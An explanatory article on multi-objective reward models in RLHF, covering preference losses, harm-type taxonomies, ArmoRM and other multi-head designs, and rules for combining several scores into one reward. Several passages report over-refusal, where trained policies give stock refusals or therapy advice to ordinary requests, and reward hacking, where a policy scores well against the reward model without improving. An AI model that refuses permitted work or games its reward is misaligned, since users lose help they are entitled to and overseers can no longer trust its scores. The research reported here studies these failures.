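# Multi-objective reward models in RLHF and the robustness of refusals across harm types

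## What does a reward model do, and why does safety have several dimensions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that people recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as clarity, tact, or good sense about a dangerous request. Its central part is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, usually a single number. That number has to be low for an answer that insults someone, gives away a stranger's address, or provides working malware, and also for one that is merely useless.

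*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers more prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this approach, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

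Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, and much of it is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. No such check exists for tact or harm, so developers still use reward models trained on preferences. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses them in the final stage to improve the model's general behaviour.

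### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state for each one, which is a long vector of internal activations. To generate text, it turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model instead uses the hidden state at the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. A linear output layer multiplies each component of that vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get one number, the answer's score.

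Nobody tells the network what the right score is. The labels only pick a winner in each pair, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns them into a training signal. It sets the probability that people prefer one answer to another by the gap between the two scores. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x$, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score, then

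$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.3 and the other −0.7. The gap is 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model in effect predicts that 88 people in 100 would prefer the first answer. The loss is about 0.13 if the annotator chose the first answer and 2.13 if the annotator chose the second, which had a predicted probability of only 0.12. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is about seven times as large when the pair is ranked wrongly as when it is ranked correctly.

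Two properties of this loss matter for safety. First, it depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.3 and 99.3 would give the same 88 per cent, so no score marks a border between safe and harmful answers. Second, the label doesn't record why an annotator rejected an answer, so rejections for rudeness and for leaking a phone number look the same in the data.

### Training the policy

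In the last step the policy $\pi$ earns reward for its answers and pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, we compare each answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. An answer that has become twice as probable contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that subtracts 0.07 from the reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

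The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of answers. A policy trained hard enough against it finds answers that score well without being better, which is known as reward hacking. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference pairs in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence mostly stayed below 100, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 from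 the reward. A difference of 0.1 shifts a predicted preference from 50 to about 52 per cent.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

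$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs directly. The reward still exists, but only as a comparison between two language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results as good as those of existing RLHF methods or better, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how such a policy behaves on prompts unlike its training data, compared with one trained on an explicit reward, and a rare kind of harmful request is a prompt of just that sort.

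### What "safe" covers

Annotators who label answers safe or unsafe need to know what counts as harm, so published datasets list the types of harm to check for. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 14. Its annotators judged each question and answer together and marked the exchange safe only if they found no risk under any of the 14 types. A prejudiced question with a firm rebuttal could therefore pass as safe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to 19 types. The two lists do not match, even though the datasets come from overlapping teams at Peking University.

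| Harm type in BeaverTails | Examples | Nearest heading in PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Hostility to a religion; crude abuse | Insulting behaviour |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | Agreeing with a slur on a group | Discriminatory behaviour |
| Violence, abetting, incitement | Arson; lessons in committing a crime | Violence; physical harm |
| Financial and property crime | Fraud, car theft, hacking | Economic crime; white-collar crime; cybercrime |
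| Privacy violation | Home addresses, stalking | Privacy violation |
| Drugs, weapons, banned goods | Home-made firearms, ivory | Drugs |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | Lying, cheating, bullying | Mental manipulation, in part |
| Sexually explicit content | Pornography, harassment | Sexual content |
| Controversial topics, politics | One-sided opinions on public figures | None |
| Misinformation on ethics, law, safety | Wrong advice on drink-driving | None |
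| Terrorism, organised crime | Bombings, trade in organs | Spread over several |
| Self-harm | Suicide, self-injury | Psychological harm, in part |
| Animal abuse | Cruelty, neglect | Animal abuse |
| Child abuse | Abduction, molestation | Sexual content, in part |

The longer list has separate headings for public health, copyright and environmental damage, but none for self-harm or child abuse. It also grades each harm as minor, moderate or severe. Accidentally sharing a friend's contact details is a minor privacy harm, while a breach that exposes millions of people's records is a severe one. A single safety score therefore has to place harms of different kinds and severities on one scale.

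Two requests covered by the BeaverTails annotator instructions show why one kind of harm cannot be reduced to another. In the first, a user asks for a cousin's home address. Private contact details are off limits even for relatives, because the model cannot know who is family. Giving the correct address is itself the harm, so the model should refuse. In the second, a user asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt. This falls under misinformation, and answering yes counts as unsafe because someone might act on it. A correct answer would prevent harm, while a refusal would leave the user without a warning. A reward model therefore cannot handle both requests by always favouring accurate answers or always favouring refusals.

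Some harm types often occur together. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the labels for discrimination and hate speech, and in PKU-SafeRLHF the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. What a reward model learns about one harm type in such a pair may well carry over to the other. This is less likely for most other pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF's longer list, which have low or even negative correlations. BeaverTails also has far fewer examples of child abuse and animal abuse than of violence.

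BeaverTails has safety labels for 333,963 question–answer pairs, counting repeat labels of the same pair, from 16,851 prompts. About 55 per cent of the labels are "unsafe". It also has 361,903 preference pairs, which annotators ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 82 per cent of the safety labels but only 61 per cent of the harmlessness rankings, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. PKU-SafeRLHF has 265,000 question–answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, most of them machine-written, and 166,800 preference pairs. Some of the preference pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others have a single label that weighs the two together.

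### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a response that declines a request. An over-refusal declines a request the model should have answered, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Over-refusals trade off against harmful answers, because a policy can avoid every harmful answer by declining every request.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most clearly when the request itself is harmful. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. Full, accurate instructions are the most helpful answer and also an extremely harmful one. Their annotators were told to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so they ranked a more workable crime plan higher. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes two answers to a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that refuses and mentions the legal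 risks is labelled more harmless, while the fuller, better organised answer is labelled more helpful. An annotator who can give only one label has to choose between the two criteria, and the data won't show how they made that choice.

Replies to ordinary requests get worse too. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness, because a policy can probably score very well on harmful prompts just by recognising them and giving a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

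### From mixed labels to separate ones

The dataset behind that work, HH-RLHF, comes from two collections. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful answer. The base set holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues largely let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant.

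They then mixed the two collections and trained one reward model with one score. Mixing was necessary, since a reward model trained on either collection alone did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the complying answer wins in the first and loses in the second. After training on both, one score worked for both, and larger models managed this more easily. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model and by 1.5 per cent in their largest. They suggested that the reward model may first sort prompts into two classes and then score each class by its own standard. If so, the single score already combined two objectives. We can't tell from the labels whether it combined more than two, because they didn't record whether an answer was bad for its malware or for its slurs. The model could easily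 misclassify prompts about a type of harm that few red-teamers had thought of.

In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues at Peking University instead separated the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared a policy trained on the two separate scores with one trained on a single combined ranking. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the first policy's answers to those of the untrained model 86 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 83 per cent for harmlessness. The figures for the second policy were 65 and 69 per cent. The two policies also differed in how training balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone. BeaverTails did not score types of harm separately. Its 14 harm types helped annotators decide what was safe, but they all fed into one harmlessness score.

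## How is a reward model with several objectives built?

A reward model can have a separate output for an objective only if its training data has separate labels for that objective. Developers get these labels by asking annotators to compare answers on each objective, asking them to rate each answer numerically, or having a language model rate the answers against written rules.

### Collecting the labels

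Comparing answers in pairs takes more labelling than rating them individually, and the gap widens as the number of answers grows. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs and ten answers make 45, and annotators have to judge every pair again for each objective. Ratings need only four or ten judgements per objective. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that two answers rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) estimates that labelling objectives separately costs two to three times as much as usual, but gives no source for the figure.

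The chip company NVIDIA chose ratings for its HelpSteer datasets. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 annotators and had at least three of them rate each answer. They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At first it was only 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings of each answer, which raised the figures to 0.79 and 0.43. Part of that rise is automatic, since dropping outlying ratings always increases agreement. They discarded about half of all annotations and ended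 with 21,362 rated answers.

Five-point ratings also miss differences that people can see. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare the HelpSteer2 answers in pairs. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases.

A language model can apply more rules to more answers than a team of annotators could. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate about 140,000 answers against ten safety rules, for a total of 1.4 million ratings. In each request, the model rated one conversation against one rule on a scale from 0 to 1.

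These ratings have errors of their own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had the same model rate the same answer ten times, and one rating in five, and often more, differed from the most frequent one. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Another risk is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer affects the rating of every quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models judge one criterion at a time for this reason. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay marking and found it no worse in language models than in people. The median halo value for the models was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters, and 0.37 on another, against 0.53 and 0.59. These values depend heavily on the statistical calibration, and essay marks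 may be a poor guide to safety ratings.

Experiments by Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, point to a more systematic error. The researchers trained one reward model on human comparisons from HH-RLHF and another on the same comparisons relabelled using a language model's ratings on safety rules. They tested both on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt higher. With 5,000 training pairs, accuracy on the safety items was 93.7 per cent with the relabelled data and 91.2 per cent with the human labels. But on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the better answer is the one that helps, accuracy was only 89.6 per cent with the relabelled data, compared with 94.0 per cent with the human labels. The language model's labels apparently made the reward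 model score refusals too highly.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, write each safety problem in two forms. A program can check the answers to one form, such as a multiple-choice question, while a language model judges the answers to the open-ended form. A penalty pulls the policy's average reward on the open-ended form towards its average on the checkable one, so the policy gains less from exploiting the judge's errors.

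### One network or several

Once they have labels, developers can train a separate reward model for each objective. Dai and colleagues do this in Safe RLHF, where a cost model scores harm and a second network scores helpfulness. Separate networks can use different data, and developers can replace one without changing the others. But every network has to score every answer during policy training, so 19 objectives would need 19 large models.

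A multi-head reward model shares one network. Each objective $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and all the outputs use the same hidden state $h$:

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot h(x,y), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

The extra outputs barely increase the model's size. In Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, the hidden state has 4,096 components, so 19 outputs add 77,824 weights. But all the outputs are computed from the same hidden state, so if it doesn't distinguish a privacy violation from an insult, none of the outputs can.

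*Pragma-VL* (2026) compared reward model designs for a model that handles images as well as text. A policy trained on a single-output reward model began giving stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests, and scored far below the model it had started from. A sequential design first trained separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, then froze them and trained a last layer to combine them. It brought only marginal gains, much smaller than those from a design that trained its outputs in parallel. How much separate outputs improve the policy therefore depends on how they are trained.

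### The loss for a vector of ratings

Numerical ratings allow a simpler loss than Bradley–Terry. If $s_{ik}$ is the rating of answer $i$ on objective $k$, the multi-output regression loss is the squared error, added up over the objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ik}\,\big(w_k \cdot h(x_i,y_i) - s_{ik}\big)^2$$

The factor $m_{ik}$ handles missing labels by taking the value 1 if the answer has a rating for that objective and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an answer has ratings of 0.75 for correctness and 1.0 for verbosity, but none for safety, and the model predicts 0.65, 0.70 and 0.20. The loss is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$, and the safety prediction has no effect on it. Developers can therefore merge datasets that rate different things. However, the labels for one objective may then come from a narrow range of prompts, and the loss doesn't constrain the model's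 predictions for that objective on other prompts.

Regression also fixes the scale of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* that this makes scores comparable across prompts. Developers can therefore set one safety score threshold for all prompts, as long as the annotators used the scale consistently.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the two losses on the same prompts and answers, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard Bradley–Terry loss reached 91.5 per cent on RewardBench, and regression on all five HelpSteer attributes reached 92.4. A weighted Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether annotators called the winner slightly better, better or much better, reached 92.7. Regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0, so the four extra outputs gave more information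 about each answer but did not improve accuracy. The best result, 94.1, came from training the model first by regression on helpfulness and then with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss.

### ArmoRM step by step

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024, combines these parts in one model. It starts from a Llama 3 8B reward model that other researchers had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team replaced its single output with 19 new ones, trained on labels from eight datasets.

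| Dataset | Examples | New outputs | What they score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | 5 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | 5 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | 5 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | 1 | Safe or unsafe |
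| Prometheus | 200,000 | 1 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | 1 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | 1 | A judge's rating |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | 0 | Adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

Only one output concerns safety. It combines all 14 harm types of BeaverTails, and about 5 per cent of the examples have a label for it. The team rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. They kept objectives with similar names separate because human annotators had rated helpfulness for HelpSteer, while GPT-4 had rated it for UltraFeedback under different instructions.

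**Regression.** The team froze the network, saved its hidden states and fitted the 19 weight vectors by linear regression on a CPU. Because the network was frozen and missing labels were left out, the 19 regressions are independent, so the 555,000 or so examples without a safety label had no effect on the safety output's weights. Anything the outputs have in common comes from their labels or from the network's earlier training.

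**Correction for length.** Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. A weighted sum of them would therefore reward long answers. To prevent this, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

ArmoRM sets $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data. It uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a simple formula would give $\lambda_k$. For example, if an objective had a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and both scores varied equally widely, $\lambda_k$ would be 0.6. With either measure, the correction holds on average over UltraFeedback, so it may be too strong or too weak for other prompts, such as dangerous requests, where a refusal is often much shorter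 than an answer that complies.

**Weighting by prompt.** A second, much smaller network, called the gating network, turns the 19 scores into one. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the model computes anyway. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and it produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. The final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores:

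$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r_k'(x,y)$$

The gating network should give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small weight when it asks for help with mathematics. Because nobody labels the right weights, the team trained the network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the loss multiplies the small gaps between them by a learned factor that starts at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to the 88 per cent preference in the earlier example.

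The gating network sets the weights from the prompt alone, so it can't raise the weight on safety when a harmless-looking prompt leads to an answer containing a stranger's address. The changing weights also make the model harder to analyse. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can treat most reward models as measuring one fixed direction in the hidden state. For ArmoRM that direction changes with every prompt, so the library offers either the 19 separate directions or their average as an approximation.

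At its release, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, just below the 89.3 of an NVIDIA model more than 40 times its size. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. The largest gains over that model were on difficult chat comparisons, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. The safety score rose from 87.8 to 92.2, while the score on easy chat comparisons fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The separate outputs may not account for all of these gains, because ArmoRM was also trained on a lot of new data.

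Other models soon outscored ArmoRM. Its average is 90.8 without the older test sets, which have half weight in the score above. By October 2024, the 70-billion-parameter model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* had reached 94.1. In January 2025, a model by Li, Gao and colleagues, the same size as ArmoRM, scored 95.1 on safety. Both newer models rate each response with a single score rather than one per objective.

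Some developers have since replaced the trained reward model with a language model that acts as judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a single judge that assesses refusals across all the harm categories in the company's policy. The judge receives different background for different tasks, such as the earlier conversation or the real intention behind a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses separate scores, but only for safety, utility and honesty. Neither system gives each harm type its own score.

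### One model for many preference mixes

ArmoRM computes its own weights, so users can't ask for a different balance of objectives. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that lets users choose the balance. Its reward model is a classifier with separate outputs for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each output gives probabilities for several levels, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5. The model is trained with cross-entropy loss, which is low when the correct level gets a high probability.

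During policy training, each prompt begins with a tag that names one or more objectives and a level for each. The system removes the tag before the reward model scores the answer. It then normalizes the reward model's output for each requested level by subtracting that output's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts objectives with two levels and objectives with five on a common scale. The reward is the sum of the normalized values for the objectives in the tag. This method uses one reward model and one policy for every combination of objectives and levels, whereas the standard alternative trains one reward model per objective and a new policy for each set of weights.

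The classifier loses accuracy quickly as the levels become finer. The 7-billion-parameter version was correct 92 per cent of the time with four categories, but 29 per cent of the time with 50 combinations of levels. A version ten times larger was correct 38 per cent of the time with 50 combinations. Even so, the policy trained with the finest levels scored higher than the standard alternative for both helpfulness (3.14 against 2.00) and harmlessness (0.76 against 0.69).

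The tags worked much better for helpfulness than for harmlessness. When Zhang and colleagues raised the requested level from lowest to highest, the helpfulness score rose from 2.5 to 3.8, while the harmlessness score rose only from 0.72 to 0.77. The harmlessness labels came from only 3,000 harmful instructions and had two levels. The weak effect is partly reassuring, since anyone who can write the tag can also request less harmlessness, but it also prevents a developer from using the tag to make a policy much safer.

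### Scoring safety rules separately

Other projects divide safety itself into many rules. Li, Gao and colleagues count 21 general safety rules at OpenAI and 133 principles at Anthropic. They generated 400 rules of their own with GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least in meaning.

Most of these rules are irrelevant to any given prompt, so Li and colleagues apply only five to each pair of answers. They favor rules on which the two answers' ratings differ most, with a bonus for rules close in meaning to the prompt. For example, if both answers respect privacy but only one contains a slur, they would favor the rule on offensive language over the one on privacy. Rating every answer on all 100 rules would be slow, so they did it once, for 63,000 pairs, and trained a small model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five best rules for new pairs. The method depends on reliable ratings, because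 erratic ones can also produce large differences.

The researchers use the rules only to label the data. They average the five ratings to pick the better response in each pair, and the final reward model, RAMO, learns a single score from 1,000 of these pairs. RAMO scored 95.1 per cent on the safety items of RewardBench, compared with 93.9 when the researchers averaged all 100 rules, 93.3 with five random rules and 92.7 for the starting model. Nearly all the improvement over the starting model came from questions that a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 77.2 to 91.2 per cent. Accuracy on harmless prompts with alarming words fell from 96.4 to 93.2 per cent.

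Li, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to help choose ten of the 100 rules, including respect for privacy, avoidance of toxic language and prevention of discrimination, and trained a multi-head reward model with one output for each rule. Their method, ENCORE, gives less weight to rules whose ratings are widely spread. It scored 88.5 per cent on the safety items, compared with 85.5 for equal weighting of the rules, 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's and 82.7 for a single-output Bradley–Terry model with the same starting weights. The ten rules are the same for every prompt, so a harm that none of them covers has no output of its own.

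### What a named output measures

Developers train an output called "privacy" on privacy labels. The output may also respond to things other than privacy, and it may not work on prompts unlike those in its training data.

Separate outputs can be redundant if their labels are highly correlated. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer, so outputs trained on these two sets of ratings will be nearly interchangeable. Helpfulness is much less correlated with coherence (0.50), complexity (0.18) and verbosity (0.06), so outputs for those attributes are more likely to measure something distinct. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a single score and separate ones on a shared network, and assumes in its theory that the single score is positively correlated with the separate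 ones.

A shared network can add correlation that the labels don't have. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their components vary together, the covariance of two outputs is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_j, r_k) = w_j^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_k$$

Two outputs can therefore be correlated even if their weight vectors are perpendicular. ArmoRM may be an example. In the *HelpSteer* labels, verbosity has a correlation of only 0.26 with helpfulness, yet Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe most of ArmoRM's objectives as highly correlated with verbosity. They give no figures, and most of the objectives come from other datasets, so the correlation could still come from the labels.

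In tests, outputs also respond to qualities other than the ones they are named for. The 70-billion-parameter model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained only on helpfulness ratings ranked 94.6 per cent of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, although it had no safety output. The safety rules of Li and colleagues overlap in a similar way. When the researchers used one randomly chosen rule as the whole reward, average accuracy over three trials was 99.3 per cent on offensive requests, 90.6 per cent on dangerous ones, and 53.6 per cent, close to chance, on harmless prompts with alarming words. An output that measured only its own rule would have little basis for ranking answers to many of these prompts. More probably, each output had partly learned the general difference between refusing and complying, which the starting model already scored. Testing whether a privacy output measures privacy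 would require pairs of answers that differ only in privacy, and pairs in which both answers respect privacy but one breaks another rule.

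## How are several scores combined into one reward?

A multi-head reward model returns a list of scores, but policy training needs one number per answer. Scalarisation is any rule that turns the list into that number. The most common rule is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

ArmoRM, for example, uses a weighted sum, and its gating network sets the weights for each prompt. In many newer systems, a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default in these systems too. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a weighted average whose weights are fixed for each type of task.

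Scores with equal weights can still influence the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge can score good answers above bad ones on every criterion but leave a much wider gap on some criteria than on others. Suppose the privacy score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when an answer stops breaching privacy, while the score for slurs rises from 0.05 to 0.95 when a slur is removed. With equal weights, removing the slur raises the reward 4.5 times as much as removing the breach.

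### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. If the two objectives are helpfulness and safety, a developer whose policy is on the front can improve one only by giving up some of the other.

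A weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose a question about a dangerous chemical has three possible answers. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.45 on both. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the full instructions get a reward of $w$, the refusal gets $1-w$, and the partial answer gets 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never gets the highest reward.

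If policies may be random, one that gives full instructions half the time and refuses otherwise averages 0.5 on both objectives, which dominates always giving the partial answer. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, that a weighted sum with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if they must be deterministic. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) likewise notes that mixtures of the policies a weighted sum finds are enough to cover the Pareto front.

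Language models sample their answers, so they count as random policies. The mixed policy in the example is still unsafe, because it gives full instructions to half of users. To rule it out, a developer has to scalarise each answer, combining its scores into one reward, before averaging over answers. If the reward is the lower of an answer's two scores, the partial answer gets 0.45 and the other two get 0, so a mixture of those two also gets 0. If the developer instead averages each objective over all answers and then takes the lower average, the mixture gets 0.5, which is more than the partial answer's 0.45.

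*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that training with fixed reward weights cannot reach parts of the Pareto front when a language model learns from its own samples, because the objectives depend on the model's parameters in a highly non-convex way. It proposes changing the reward weights during training.

The balance between objectives can also be hard to control by adjusting weights. Qiu and colleagues consider two answers that score 0.2 and 0.8 on one objective and 0.8 and 0.2 on the other. Giving either objective a weight above one half always selects the answer that scores higher on it, and at exactly one half all mixtures of the two answers tie. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best achievable value. With suitable weights, this can make any mixture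 the unique best choice. In RLHF, the KL penalty already makes the switch between answers more gradual. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy chooses the favoured answer about 65 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.55 and about 77 per cent at 0.6.

### One example under several rules

Suppose a reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on four harm types, where a harm score of 1 means the answer is safe. Answer A does most of what the user asked but reveals a stranger's home address. It scores 0.9 on helpfulness, 1 on three harm types and 0 on the fourth. Answer B is a refusal that scores 0.3 on helpfulness and 1 on all four harm types.

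| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half helpfulness, half mean safety | 0.825 | 0.65 | A |
| Helpfulness × mean safety | 0.675 | 0.30 | A |
| Helpfulness × lowest safety score | 0 | 0.30 | B |
| Lowest of all five scores | 0 | 0.30 | B |
| Geometric mean of all five | 0 | 0.79 | B |
| Soft minimum of all five (temperature 1) | 0.59 | 0.77 | B |
| Mean of all five | 0.78 | 0.86 | B |
| Mean of all five, minus their variance | 0.63 | 0.78 | B |
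| Lower-third quantile of all five | 0.93 | 1.00 | B |
| Median of all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Half mean safety, half helpfulness, with helpfulness set to 0 if any safety score is below 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.65 | B |

An equal split lets A make up for a complete privacy failure with helpfulness, because averaging the safety scores shrinks the failure to a quarter of its size. Multiplying helpfulness by mean safety doesn't solve this, since the mean is still 0.75. OpenAI has used a product of helpfulness and safety as a reward, but whether such a product blocks a severe failure depends on how the safety score combines the harm types. Multiplying by the lowest safety score reduces A's reward to zero.

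A developer could instead raise the weight on mean safety. B scores higher than A once that weight passes 71 per cent. Taking the plain mean of all five scores also raises the weight on safety, because four of the five measure it. But the threshold depends on how many harm types the safety average covers. With the 19 harm types of PKU-SafeRLHF and the same single failure, the threshold would be 92 per cent. A longer list of harm types therefore reduces the penalty for failing on any one of them, unless the developer also changes the weights.

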